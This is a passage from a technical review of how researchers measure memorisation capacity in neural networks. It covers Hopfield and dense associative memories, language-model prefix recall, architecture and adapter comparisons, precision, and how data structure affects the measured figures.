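The last column counts the weight between each pair of units once, and the first row includes a deduction for the wrong bits. The limits move further apart as the network grows. With a million units, the loosest criterion allows 138,000 patterns and the strictest about 18,000, a ratio of nearly eight instead of four.

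All three limits apply when the cue is the complete, undamaged pattern. They show how many patterns are stable or nearly stable, but not how much damage the network can repair.

### Giving up capacity for wider basins

Other weights could make far more patterns stable. Each unit is a perceptron whose inputs are the other units, so by Cover's count the best weights can store about 2N patterns in a network of N units, or about 2,000 patterns in 1,000 units. But at that limit, some units' weighted sums are so close to zero that a few wrong inputs would change their sign.

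Elizabeth Gardner's calculation, which Cruciani reproduces, includes a safety margin. Every total must have the right sign and exceed a margin κ, measured in standard deviations of the total for random inputs. The largest number of patterns per unit is then

$$\alpha(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt\right]^{-1}$$

The weights can represent at most 2 patterns per unit with no margin, 0.96 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.52 with a margin of 1. A network of 1,000 units that needs a margin of 1 can therefore hold at most about 520 patterns. A particular storage rule may fall far short of these limits.

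Lansner and colleagues compared seven Hebbian rules, which set each weight according to how often the two units it connects are active together. Their patterns were sparse, with 48 active units out of 2,304 in the largest networks. When they replaced 10% of the active units in each cue at random, the simplest rule stored 0.16 bits per weight and the best one 0.55. The two best rules, both derived from Bayesian probability, stored about three times as many patterns as the simplest.

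Rules can rank differently by the number of patterns they hold than by bits per weight. One rule held at least as many patterns as a similar rule but scored only 0.16 bits per weight, compared with 0.31, because it has twice as many weights. Its weight from unit A to unit B can differ from the weight from B to A, so the two are counted separately.

The 90% standard also sets the maximum load below the level at which the network stores the most information. In a network of 400 units, stored information peaked at 0.64 bits per weight, at a load where only about half of the cues led to error-free recall.

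These totals count every bit of the recalled pattern, including those the cue supplied. In the 400-unit network, a pattern has 20 modules, each with one of its 20 units active, for a total of 86 bits. A cue with two modules replaced leaves only about 16 of those bits unknown. Counting all 86 is still reasonable, because the damage can fall on any module and the weights must be able to restore whichever ones are damaged. Lansner and colleagues also found that the number of patterns stayed about the same for damage of up to 25%.

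### How small a cue can be

Härmä and colleagues describe a measure called the minimum cue length, which they credit to Steinberg and co-workers. It is the ratio L₀/L, where L is the pattern's length and L₀ is the length of the shortest cue that gives a very small recall error. If a network needs a 16-token cue to recall a 64-token sequence, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio depends on how many items the network holds and how much error counts as small.

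*Associative Memories via Predictive Coding* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows how much recall depends on the load. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its activity, and during training also its weights, to reduce the prediction errors. To test recall, Salvatori and colleagues froze the weights, fixed the supplied pixels and let the network fill in the rest. They counted an image as recalled if the error was below 0.001, a level at which they could see no difference from the original.

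Shallow networks that had stored 50 small photographs recalled all of them from a quarter of their pixels, and about half of them from an eighth. With 500 stored photographs, these networks recalled none from less than half of the pixels, however wide their layers were. But a network with ten layers recalled 74% of 500 photographs from a quarter of the pixels and over 98% from half. Autoencoders built for comparison recalled 48% and 72% respectively.

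The result of zero for shallow networks also depends on the tolerance, because most of the images that failed were correct but slightly noisy. Salvatori and colleagues first applied the limit of 0.005 that they used for noisy cues, but every image passed, so they chose a stricter one. The minimum cue varied even when the tolerance and load were fixed. In a separate test with 50 pictures of goldfish, a network with 1,024 hidden units recalled every picture from an eighth of its pixels.

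Recall tests can underestimate a network's capacity if the network was trained on too many examples. Salvatori and colleagues trained networks with 256 and 512 hidden units on 500 photographs and recovered nearly all of them from noisy copies. When they trained the same designs on 1,000 or 1,500 photographs, they recovered no more than 200. The networks could clearly hold more than that, but the extra images left fewer photographs with a usable basin of attraction.

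A cue can also be something linked to the item. Salvatori and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions, then gave them only a caption, encoded as 25 numbers, from which to recall the photograph's 3,072 colour values. Most of the networks recovered most of a set of 25 photographs. For a set of 100, only networks with nine or eleven hidden layers recovered more than half. The caption contains less than 1% as many values as the image, so almost all the detail must come from the network. Recall from a caption is therefore stronger evidence of memorisation than recall from half of the pixels, where a network might fill some gaps by blending neighbouring colours.

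### What the network returns when recall fails

When recall fails, the network can produce a blurred version of the right item, a different stored item, or a spurious state that matches nothing in the training set. The type of failure helps show whether the network has lost the item or still stores it but cannot reach it from the cue.

Salvatori and colleagues ran the same kind of test on modern Hopfield networks, which keep the stored photographs directly in their weights. Out of 50 to 500 photographs, these networks recalled at most five from partial cues and at most nine from noisy ones. In most failures, the network returned a perfect copy of the wrong photograph. All the photographs were stored in the network, so the low recall rate reflects poor retrieval.

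Tamamori (2025), in *Quantitative attractor analysis of high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks*, studied how recall fails in a network that compares its current state with every stored pattern. A network of 500 units recalled up to 2,000 random patterns almost perfectly from lightly damaged cues. Recall counted as successful only if every bit was right. With moderately damaged cues, performance began to decline at about 1,000 patterns. At loads below 1.5 patterns per unit, nearly all failures ended in another stored pattern. With heavier loads and severe damage, spurious states became the main cause of failure.

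### Comparing networks of different sizes

Tamamori also found that an unsuitable setting could make larger networks look worse. The network measures how similar two patterns x and y are with the kernel

$$K(x,y) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

where a larger γ means that similarity falls off faster with distance. A common rule of thumb is γ = 1/N. Under this rule, the number of patterns per unit fell as the networks grew from 100 to 500 units. Tamamori then tuned γ for each size and found that the best value was about 2/N for networks of up to 250 units and 5/N for 500 units. With those settings, the recall curves for all three sizes nearly coincided when plotted against patterns per unit, so capacity grew in proportion to N.

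The squared distance between two random patterns is about 2N, so under the rule of thumb their similarity is e⁻², or 0.135, at every network size. The decline probably occurs because, at a fixed number of patterns per unit, a larger network holds more patterns, and each adds some interference. At γ = 5/N, the similarity between random patterns drops to 0.00005.

The tuned kernel network stores 2,000 patterns in 500 units, or 4 per unit, compared with 0.138 per unit for the classical network. This comparison overstates its advantage, because it learns one new number per unit for each added pattern, while the classical network has the same number of weights however many patterns it stores. With 2,000 patterns, the kernel network has a million learned numbers and stores a million bits, or one bit per learned number. It also has to keep the patterns themselves to compare them with its current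 state.

Dense associative memories store more patterns by making the energy valley around each one steeper. Krotov and colleagues estimate that a network of D units can hold about D/6.6 patterns if each weight connects a pair of units, and about D²/20 if each weight connects a group of three. For 1,000 units, that is about 150 patterns compared with 50,000. But the second network also needs more weights, about 166 million compared with 500,000, so both designs store about 0.3 bits per weight.

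### Are distinct minima memories?

Some studies count a network's minima, the states where it can settle, instead of testing recall. Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The network settled into 57,913 distinct minima for these images. A network with 500 hidden units had 49,982 minima for 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

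These counts show that the network can tell most of the images apart, but not that it memorised them. The network for digits has 39,200 weights, which could store only 21 bits per image even at a full 32 bits per weight. The training rule also rewards reproducing the input image, so much of the detail in the output can come from the cue, as in an autoencoder that copies its input.

Distinct minima can exist even without training. Kafraj and colleagues prove that a network with random weights and enough visible units has a stable state for nearly every on–off combination of its hidden units. With 50 hidden units, that is about 10¹⁵ states, none of which stores an item. In the trained networks, images outside the training set also settled into distinct minima. For example, two unseen versions of the digit 6 ended in different states, each preserving the details of its own image.

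Kafraj and colleagues report 98% recall performance for the digits, measured as the share of recalled digits that a separate classifier assigned to the correct class. A network could turn every 6 into the same standard 6 and still score well. The classifier was also right 98% of the time on the network's versions of digits that the network had never stored, so the score does not distinguish memorised images from new ones.

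Part of the disagreement is about what the word "memory" means. Krotov and colleagues call any minum a memory, including one that reflects what many training items have in common. Lansner and colleagues deliberately produced such minima by training networks on distorted copies of patterns, never on the originals. With most of the seven rules, about five copies were enough for the networks to recall 90% of the originals without error. This is useful, but it is not recall of a training item. To measure memorisation capacity, an experimenter would have to store random images, supply damaged copies and check whether each result is close to its own original.

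### Prefixes as cues for language models

The usual cue for a language model is a prefix, the opening tokens of a training text. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token pieces of web text. They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of a piece, generated the rest by taking the most probable token at each step, and checked whether the output matched the original exactly.

Correctly continuing a sequence of random tokens would prove that the model had stored the sequence, because the chance of guessing 32 tokens in a row from 2,048 possible tokens is 1 in 2³⁵². With ordinary text, a model can complete a familiar phrase, a list of months or a sum without having been trained on that particular text. The recall rate on training texts therefore needs to be compared with the same model's completion rate on texts from the same source that it was not trained on.

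Morris and colleagues compared how often models completed their training texts with how often they completed 10,000 unseen texts. Models trained on very small sets completed all of their training texts. The rate fell as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen texts. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for large datasets without duplicates, generalisation explains all the successful completions.

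That conclusion holds for the average text, but a few texts could still be memorised. If a model completes 1% of unseen texts, a sample of 10,000 measures that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. In a training set of a million texts, that margin is large enough for 2,000 memorised ones to go undetected. Morris and colleagues found at least one clear case. A model trained on more English text than it could hold reproduced an entire Japanese passage from a single token, a minimum cue length of at most 1/64.

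As with random sequences, a low recall rate doesn't show that a model has stored little, because one wrong token makes the whole continuation count as a failure. Morris and colleagues also tested whether a model's loss on a text can be used to tell if the text was in the training set. For some models this test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the same models completed none of their training texts from a prefix.

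## How architecture changes measured capacity

To find out whether one design stores more than another, an experimenter has to give both the same number of parameters, the same data and the same amount of tuning. Collins and colleagues did this for recurrent networks. They set a limit on the number of parameters and made each network's layers as large as the limit allowed.

Comparing architectures with the same number of units, rather than the same number of parameters, would favour designs with many weights per unit. A plain recurrent layer has one set of weights. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a popular recurrent design, has four sets, one for new content and three for gates, which multiply other signals by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of them passes. With the same number of units, an LSTM has about four times as many parameters, so it would seem to hold about four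 times as much information even if both designs stored the same number of bits per parameter.

Tuning matters because some designs are harder to train. When Collins and colleagues chose training settings at random for a bracket-counting task, training broke down in 18.7% of runs with plain eight-layer networks and in 4.0% of runs with LSTMs. A study that tried just a few settings could easily underestimate the plain network's capacity.

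### Gates in recurrent networks

After more than 1,000 tuning attempts at each size, the plain recurrent network stored slightly more bits per parameter than any gated design. A network with a single gate came next, followed by the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the LSTM and the new intersection RNN, which all have two or more gates. This order held on average across depths and sizes, but the differences were small.

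Imperfect tuning is unlikely to explain why the plain network had the highest measured capacity, since it was among the hardest to train and poor settings would have hurt it most. The gated networks learned the difficult tasks faster, and only they succeeded at greater depths. Collins and colleagues consider easier training worth a small loss of capacity.

### Convolutional networks, MLPs and vision transformers

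Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared three network designs for images. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers used 20 million computer-generated images in ten classes to have enough data. They measured effective model complexity (EMC), the size of the largest training set that a network fits perfectly.

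Convolutional networks had the highest EMC at every size when the labels were correct. They also came first with random labels, which give a network no class patterns to learn, so better generalisation can't be the whole explanation. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design uses parameters more efficiently. One plausible reason is that a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions, and so computes many features of an image from few parameters.

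The images in the random-label test kept their spatial structure, which may have helped the convolutional networks tell them apart. In another test, the researchers applied the same shuffle to the pixels of every image. The convolutional networks then fitted fewer images, while the MLPs fitted as many as before.

Tuning was also much less extensive than in the recurrent experiments, covering a small grid of batch sizes and learning rates, with standard settings for the rest. The convergence checks help prevent training from stopping too early, but the settings may still suit one design better than another.

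### Depth and width

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that adding layers to a convolutional network raised EMC more per added parameter than widening the existing layers. This was true for random labels too. The best results came from ResNet-RS, a published recipe in which the way a network is enlarged depends on its size and the length of training.

Transformers show no such advantage for depth. Morris and colleagues measured 16 combinations of depth and width, including these six, all trained at 32-bit precision:

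| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 535,000 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 128 | 667,000 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.78 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.12 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 3.89 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.12 million | 4.01 |

Two-layer networks did slightly better than eight-layer networks of similar size, and only the wide single-layer network was clearly worse. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that single-layer models did slightly worse and that depth otherwise had no effect. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* finds that the width needed to memorise N facts grows with the logarithm of N.

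*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* seems to show a larger effect. Its 12-layer transformers stored about 1 bit per parameter and its single-layer ones about 0.5. But the 12-layer models trained for 200,000 steps and the single-layer ones for 80,000, so depth may not be the cause. Within each group, the study found that capacity depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how they were divided between the number of attention heads and the width of each head.

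Tests on simpler networks show where extra layers start to increase capacity. Liu (2026), in *Memory 1*, trained a single linear layer to assign one of 40 random labels to lists of random numbers. The layer memorised about four items per input number, which came to about 40 items for lists of 10 numbers and 160 for lists of 40. These totals depended on the learning rate. A fixed rate was too low for the smallest layer, whose count was still rising slowly on large datasets, and too high for the largest, whose count fell after its peak.

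Liu's follow-up, *Memory 2*, measured storage in bits and found about 1 bit per parameter for a linear model and 2.4 for a two-layer MLP with an output layer on top. A linear model is therefore too simple to explain the figures for transformers. With a three-layer MLP, the number of stored bits grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layers, while the number of parameters grew roughly with the square of the width, so storage per parameter fell as the network widened. Liu kept the input at 10 numbers throughout and suspects that widening it along with the hidden layers would make storage proportional to parameters again, but has not tested this.

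### Activation functions

Studies disagree about which activation function gives the highest capacity. In the convolutional networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, rectified linear units (ReLUs) gave a higher EMC than tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1, for both correct and random labels. The tanh networks also passed the convergence checks, so the researchers don't think ReLUs merely made training easier.

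Collins and colleagues found the reverse in recurrent networks. Runs with ReLUs stored at most about 3.5 bits per parameter, compared with an average of about 5 across all designs. For most designs, the automatic tuner could choose between tanh and ReLU, so it may have tried ReLU less often. But one design that used only ReLUs and had its own full tuning search also reached only about 3.5 bits.

The two results can both be right. A recurrent network applies the same weights and activation function repeatedly, so values with no upper limit can grow at each step. A convolutional network passes each image through its layers only once. Neither study tested this explanation.

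In Liu's two-layer MLPs, replacing ReLU with its square or with SiLU, a similar but smooth function, raised capacity. In theory, higher powers of ReLU should store even more, but they made training unstable. Liu saw the same trade-off with sin(fx). When f is low, the function is almost a straight line and capacity is low. Capacity rises with f until training breaks down.

In large language models, the choice between similar smooth activation functions hardly matters. Allen-Zhu and Li saw no noticeable change in capacity when they replaced SiLU with GELU, which GPT-2 uses. A more unusual choice may matter more. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained small transformers on medical facts and got the highest and most stable capacity with softmax as the activation function.

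### A formula for the capacity of a transformer

Härmä and colleagues wanted a formula for choosing the right size of transformer for a given number of items. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and an MLP part, also called the feed-forward layer. Attention lets each position in a sequence use information from earlier positions by averaging their vectors, with weights that depend on the content. Several attention heads do this in parallel.

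Their formula predicts the number of memorised sequences C from the vector size B, the number of heads H and the sequence length N. In the experiments, C rose roughly in a straight line as B increased, then levelled off. A formula with that shape is

$$C = \min\bigl(f(H,N)\,B,\ \alpha H+\beta\bigr), \qquad f(H,N)=\frac{a}{N^{\,bH+c}+d}+e$$

Here f is the slope of the line and αH + β is the ceiling. The other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. The slope falls as sequences get longer, but it falls less when the network has more heads.

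The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the maximum must be a mistake. The fitted ceiling for a network with one layer and one head is 3,763 + 8,741 = 12,504 sequences. With a maximum, such a network would memorise that many even if it used a single number to represent each token, and a large network would have no ceiling. Härmä and colleagues' own example also requires a minimum, because they give networks with two million parameters capacities of 1,600 sequences with two heads and 3,300 with four, far below the fitted ceilings.

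A more serious problem is that some fitted ceilings exceed the 16,000 sequences in the library. The fitted ceiling is 16,266 for one layer with two heads, 23,792 for one layer with four heads, and 19,200 for two layers with one head. Nobody could have observed a limit at these values, and the size of the library probably set the ceiling in most cases. Only the ceiling for one layer with one head is clearly below 16,000, and it could reflect either a real limit or training that stopped too early.

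The rising part of the curve, where capacity grew linearly with B, is more informative. Each head had a fixed size of 128, so the number of attention weights grows in proportion to B, while the number of feed-forward weights usually grows with the square of B. Capacity therefore grew linearly with the number of attention weights but more slowly than the total number of parameters. This agrees with Härmä and colleagues' observation that smaller networks memorised more tokens per parameter.

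But these networks were far below any limit set by their parameters. At 7 bits per sequence, 3,300 sequences contain 23,100 bits, or about 0.01 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured about 300 times as many bits per parameter. Härmä and colleagues had frozen the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into token scores. They also scored only one token per sequence and stopped training when progress stalled.

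The formula has seven constants, compared with 56 in the polynomial that the researchers compared it with, and about half the average error. However, it fitted poorly on networks with five heads, more than any in the data used for the fit, so it is best used for networks like those it was fitted to.

### Adapters on a frozen model

Tan and colleagues measured how much a transformer can store when most of it is frozen. They used LoRA, a common way to customise a language model without retraining it. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

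$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter for that matrix. The scale a is fixed. The rank r sets the adapter's size. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the adapter for a matrix with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs has r(d₁ + d₂) new parameters. For example, one MLP matrix in the small test model has 192 inputs and 768 outputs, or 147,456 weights, while a rank-5 adapter for it has only 4,800 parameters.

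They trained adapters on random token sequences and compared them with full training of the same 2.2-million-parameter model. After 256,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| What they trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on attention and MLP | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter on attention and MLP | 37,000 | 2.99 |
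| Rank-1 adapter on attention and MLP | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

All the LoRA adapters stored fewer bits per parameter than the whole model, but the largest came within 14% of it. Adapters with higher ranks stored more bits per parameter. From rank 1 to rank 16, the number of parameters rose 16-fold and the number of stored bits about 23-fold.

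The last row is for prompt tuning, which trains only a set of vectors placed before the input. It stored about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA adapter of the same size. Theorists have proved that a transformer of fixed size can memorise any number of sequences given a long enough prompt, so this is another case where training stores much less than the network could hold.

Adapters on larger models gave similar or lower figures. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. Adapters on three Pythia models stored between 0.73 and 1.32 bits per parameter in 16,000 steps. The two smallest Pythia models started with more than three times the excess codelength of Qwen2.5-0.5B on random tokens, and their adapters had to remove this excess first. This explains at most part of the difference, because the largest Pythia model started with about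 the same excess as Qwen2.5-0.5B and its adapter still stored less.

Tan and colleagues regard 2 bits per parameter as a lower bound. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

### Attention or MLP layers

With about the same number of parameters, adapters on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention layers. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

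Part of the gap comes from a difference in learning speed. The MLP adapter stored 1.9 times as much as the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, 1.65 times as much after 64,000 and 1.5 times as much after 256,000, so the gap might shrink further with more training. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, but the attention adapter was very sensitive to the learning rate, storing 0.53 bits per parameter at one rate and nothing at a rate three times higher. The factor of 1.5 is better supported than the factor of four because it comes from longer training and the gap appeared in all three repeated runs.

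Härmä and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They froze the feed-forward layers of a two-layer transformer so that each one passed its input through unchanged. The network memorised as many sequences as before with small vectors and apparently more with large ones, perhaps only because it needed less training. They concluded that the feed-forward layers did not contribute to memorisation and most of the capacity was in attention.

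The two experiments measure different things. Härmä and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers and trained the attention layers in full. If attention alone can hold all the items, removing the feed-forward layers will not change the result, however much those layers could store. Tan and colleagues gave each part an equal number of new parameters and filled them until they could hold no more.

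The tasks also differ in how much information each sequence carried, which was 7 bits in Härmä and colleagues' experiments and 704 bits in the adapter tests. A network that stores about 0.01 bits per parameter has much unused capacity, so removing its feed-forward layers need not reduce how much it memorises.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied the same question with models close to their capacity limit. They removed all MLP layers from GPT-2 models and trained the models on fictional biographies. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored less than two thirds as much per parameter as complete models. Cutting the MLP layers to a quarter of their size made almost no difference in either case. Attention layers can therefore store as much per parameter as MLP layers, but they need longer training.

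Gated MLP layers, used by the LLaMA and Mistral families of language models, also slowed learning. At 100 exposures, these models stored 1.3 times less per parameter than GPT-2, even with the best learning rate. Allen-Zhu and Li closed most of this gap in large LLaMA-style models by replacing the gated layers with standard ones. At 1,000 exposures, the designs stored almost the same amount per parameter, although the smallest LLaMA models stored slightly less. A comparison made only after short training would therefore have underestimated the capacity of the gated models.

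When a transformer has both attention and MLP layers, the MLP layers seem to hold most of what it memorises. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, single-layer networks learned one set of random sequences and then a second set, which made them forget the first. The researchers then restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights. The networks predicted the first set better than chance, so the MLP must have held at least some of the memories.

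The attention part identified which sequence the network was reading, and the MLP supplied the next token. A simple classifier correctly identified which of 1,000 new sequences was being read in more than 80% of cases when given the attention part's output, compared with less than 50% when given the MLP's output. Networks with all attention weights set to zero failed to learn the sequences.

Attention layers can also store some of the facts a transformer memorises. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) inserted fact-storing MLPs into transformers and found that transformers of a given size held two to eight times as many facts when the test required only 99% accuracy on the training data as they did under a stricter test. The paper suggests that in the easier test, the surrounding attention layers stored some of the facts in their own parameters.

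### One frozen number that cut capacity by three quarters

Tan and colleagues also tested whether an adapter needs a pretrained model. They attached the same rank-16 adapter to three frozen models of identical design. One was trained on Wikipedia text, one was trained on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, and the third kept its random starting weights. The adapter on the random model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, which suggests it needed the features learned in pretraining.

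The real cause was the scale of the output. A language model gives each possible token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the random model, the frozen output layer could raise one token's score to at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. Even then, the token's probability would be only

$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8}+2047}\approx 2\%$$

Even a perfectly remembered token would therefore take about 5.5 bits to encode, half of the original 11. The pretrained models had learned larger output weights, which allowed scores of about 18 and 27, high enough for near-certain predictions.

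The researchers then added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores:

| Frozen model | Bits per parameter, fixed scale | Bits per parameter, trainable scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 3.23 |
| Pretrained on artificial sequences | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia text | 2.80 | 2.96 |

With this change, the random model supported more storage than either pretrained one. The adapter already had enough capacity before the change, but the frozen output layer kept the stored information from reaching the model's predictions. Pretraining may slightly hinder storage, because the adapter first has to override the model's confident predictions about tokens that are now random.

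This makes any comparison between partly frozen networks risky. Härmä and colleagues froze the output layer as well as the embeddings. The scale of that output layer could be one reason their networks stored so little per parameter, but nobody has tested this.

Freezing the embeddings also removes storage that a network could use. In the smallest model Morris and colleagues tested, the token embeddings make up 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 of the 80,400 parameters. That model stored 4.23 bits per parameter, the most of any combination they tested, so its embeddings must have held a large share of the information.

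### Precision

Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raises measured capacity only slightly, although it could in principle double the capacity. Morris and colleagues trained the same designs in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and in fp32, a 32-bit one. The average rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, or by 9%. The networks used about 22% of the available bits in bf16 and 12% in fp32, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

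Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, shows how much precision the stored information needs. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit numbers and rounded the weights afterwards. At 8 bits per weight, even models storing about 2 bits per parameter lost almost none of that information, but at 4 bits per weight, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

For a fixed amount of disk space, 8-bit weights therefore store more knowledge than 4-bit weights. A model with a billion 8-bit weights would hold about 2 billion bits of knowledge, while one with 2 billion 4-bit weights would take up the same space but hold only about 1.4 billion. These figures are for a single rounding method, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models trained at low precision might lose less.

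Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a convolutional network with four times as many weights, each 8 bits instead of 32. It could fit about one random label for every four parameters, or one per 32 bits of storage. With ten classes, that is roughly 0.8 bits per parameter.

### Parameters that are rarely active

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. The model therefore has far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and its capacity could depend on either the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

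Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every MLP in GPT-2 with 32 experts. For vectors of size d, each layer had 64d² expert weights and 4d² attention weights. Each token used 2d² of the expert weights and all the attention weights, for a total of 6d² out of 68d², or 8.8%. If capacity depended only on the weights each token used, capacity per stored parameter should have fallen by a factor of about 11. It fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100.

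A mixture-of-experts model can store different facts in different experts, so an expert that is idle for one token may hold the fact needed for another. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) uses this result to interpret tests of small language models after severe quantisation. One of the two mixture-of-experts models it tested lost knowledge of rare words in a way that fitted its total number of parameters better than the much smaller number active for each token.

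## How the content of the data changes measured capacity

The same network, trained in the same way, can fit far more items from some datasets than from others. The main reason is that a network has to store a pattern only once, however many items share it.

Suppose a network has room for 10,000 bits and every item has one of two labels. If coin tosses decide the labels, each takes one bit, so the network can fit 10,000 items. If a simple rule gives the right label for 90% of the items, the network can learn the rule and store only which items are exceptions. That takes about 0.47 bits per item, so the same 10,000 bits now cover about 21,000 items. The table ignores the few bits that the rule itself takes up:

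| Items that follow the rule | Bits needed per item | Items that fit in 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 12,300 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 21,300 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 |

The network stores the same number of bits per parameter in every row. A count of items from structured data therefore reflects both memory and generalisation, the ability to handle items the network has not seen. This also applies to facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* found that well-tuned transformers could be smaller when some facts followed from others, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling".

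### Photographs, noise and shuffled pixels

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured EMC, the largest training set a network fits perfectly, on seven standard datasets. Networks fitted the most items from tabular data, such as records of people's incomes or of forest plots. Among the image datasets, EMC was higher for those where networks classify new images more accurately. It was highest for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where networks get over 99% of new images right, and lowest for ImageNet.

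These datasets also differ in their number of classes, from two to 1,000. The researchers therefore merged the classes in several datasets into two. This raised EMC for the image datasets, but it was still higher for the tabular data, so the number of classes explains only part of the difference.

To change one property at a time, they made four versions of their computer-generated photographs:

| Version | Convolutional networks | MLPs |
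|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Fit more images than they have parameters | Fit fewer images than they have parameters |
| Correct labels, same pixel shuffle for every image | Fit fewer than without the shuffle | Fit as many as without the shuffle |
| Random labels | Fit far fewer than with correct labels | Fit far fewer than with correct labels |
| Gaussian noise instead of photographs | Fit more than with random labels, but far fewer than with correct labels | Fit more than with correct labels |

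The pixel shuffle makes no difference to an MLP because each first-layer unit connects to every pixel and starts with random weights. A convolutional network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle destroys.

MLPs fitted more noise images than correctly labelled photographs, even though noise has no rule that links an image to its label. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that random images are easier to separate because they lie far apart. Each label carries the same number of bits in both cases, so the networks stored more bits when the inputs were easier to tell apart. Measuring capacity with randomly labelled photographs will therefore give a lower figure than measuring it with noise.

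Zhang and colleagues had found that networks begin to fit noise images sooner than randomly labelled photographs, and they gave a similar explanation. But Attri and Guth found that noise images were the hardest to memorise. To fit twice as many items, their convolutional networks had to be about 15–32% wider with correct labels, 32% wider with random labels and 41–62% wider with random pixels.

Some of this difficulty may come from training. In one of Attri and Guth's wider networks, random pixels were slightly easier to learn than random labels. Their fitted curves imply that, for very large sets, this network needs about 29 presentations of each random-pixel image to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 35 for a randomly labelled photograph and 10 for a correctly labelled one. Training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, and no run lasted more than 100 epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues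 checked that their networks had converged, so their result is better evidence about capacity.

### Correct labels and performance on new data

If networks fit more items with correct labels than with random ones because they generalise, the networks that gain most from correct labels should also do best on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this on networks of various sizes. They calculated the percentage by which each network's EMC was higher with correct labels than with random ones, and compared it with the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. The correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for MLPs, so networks that gained more from correct labels tended to have smaller gaps.

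For example, a network that fits 10,000 images with random labels and 30,000 with correct ones fits 200% more images when the labels are correct. If it stores the same number of bits in both cases, each correct label takes a third as many bits as a random one. The correlation supports this account but doesn't prove it, because the networks also differed in size, which could affect both measures.

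### Learning the rule before the exceptions

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* showed in 2017 that networks respond differently to real and random data from the start of training. The researchers trained an MLP for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 items. With real data, the network got some items right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the error rates varied between items no more than chance would produce. With random labels on real images, they varied more than chance would produce, which suggests that the network was still using patterns in the images.

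The same study mixed the two kinds of data by giving between 20% and 80% of the items random labels. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the networks had fitted their training sets, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the general patterns first and the exceptions later. An experimenter who stops training early on such data will therefore mostly count items that follow the general patterns.

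The study also found that larger sets took more epochs to fit, and that the slowdown was worse for noise than for real data. This seems to contradict Attri and Guth, whose networks needed fewer epochs for larger sets. The studies used different networks, and both trends could be real. Adding items may slow training when a network is nearly full, because little capacity is left for them, but speed it up when the network has plenty of room.

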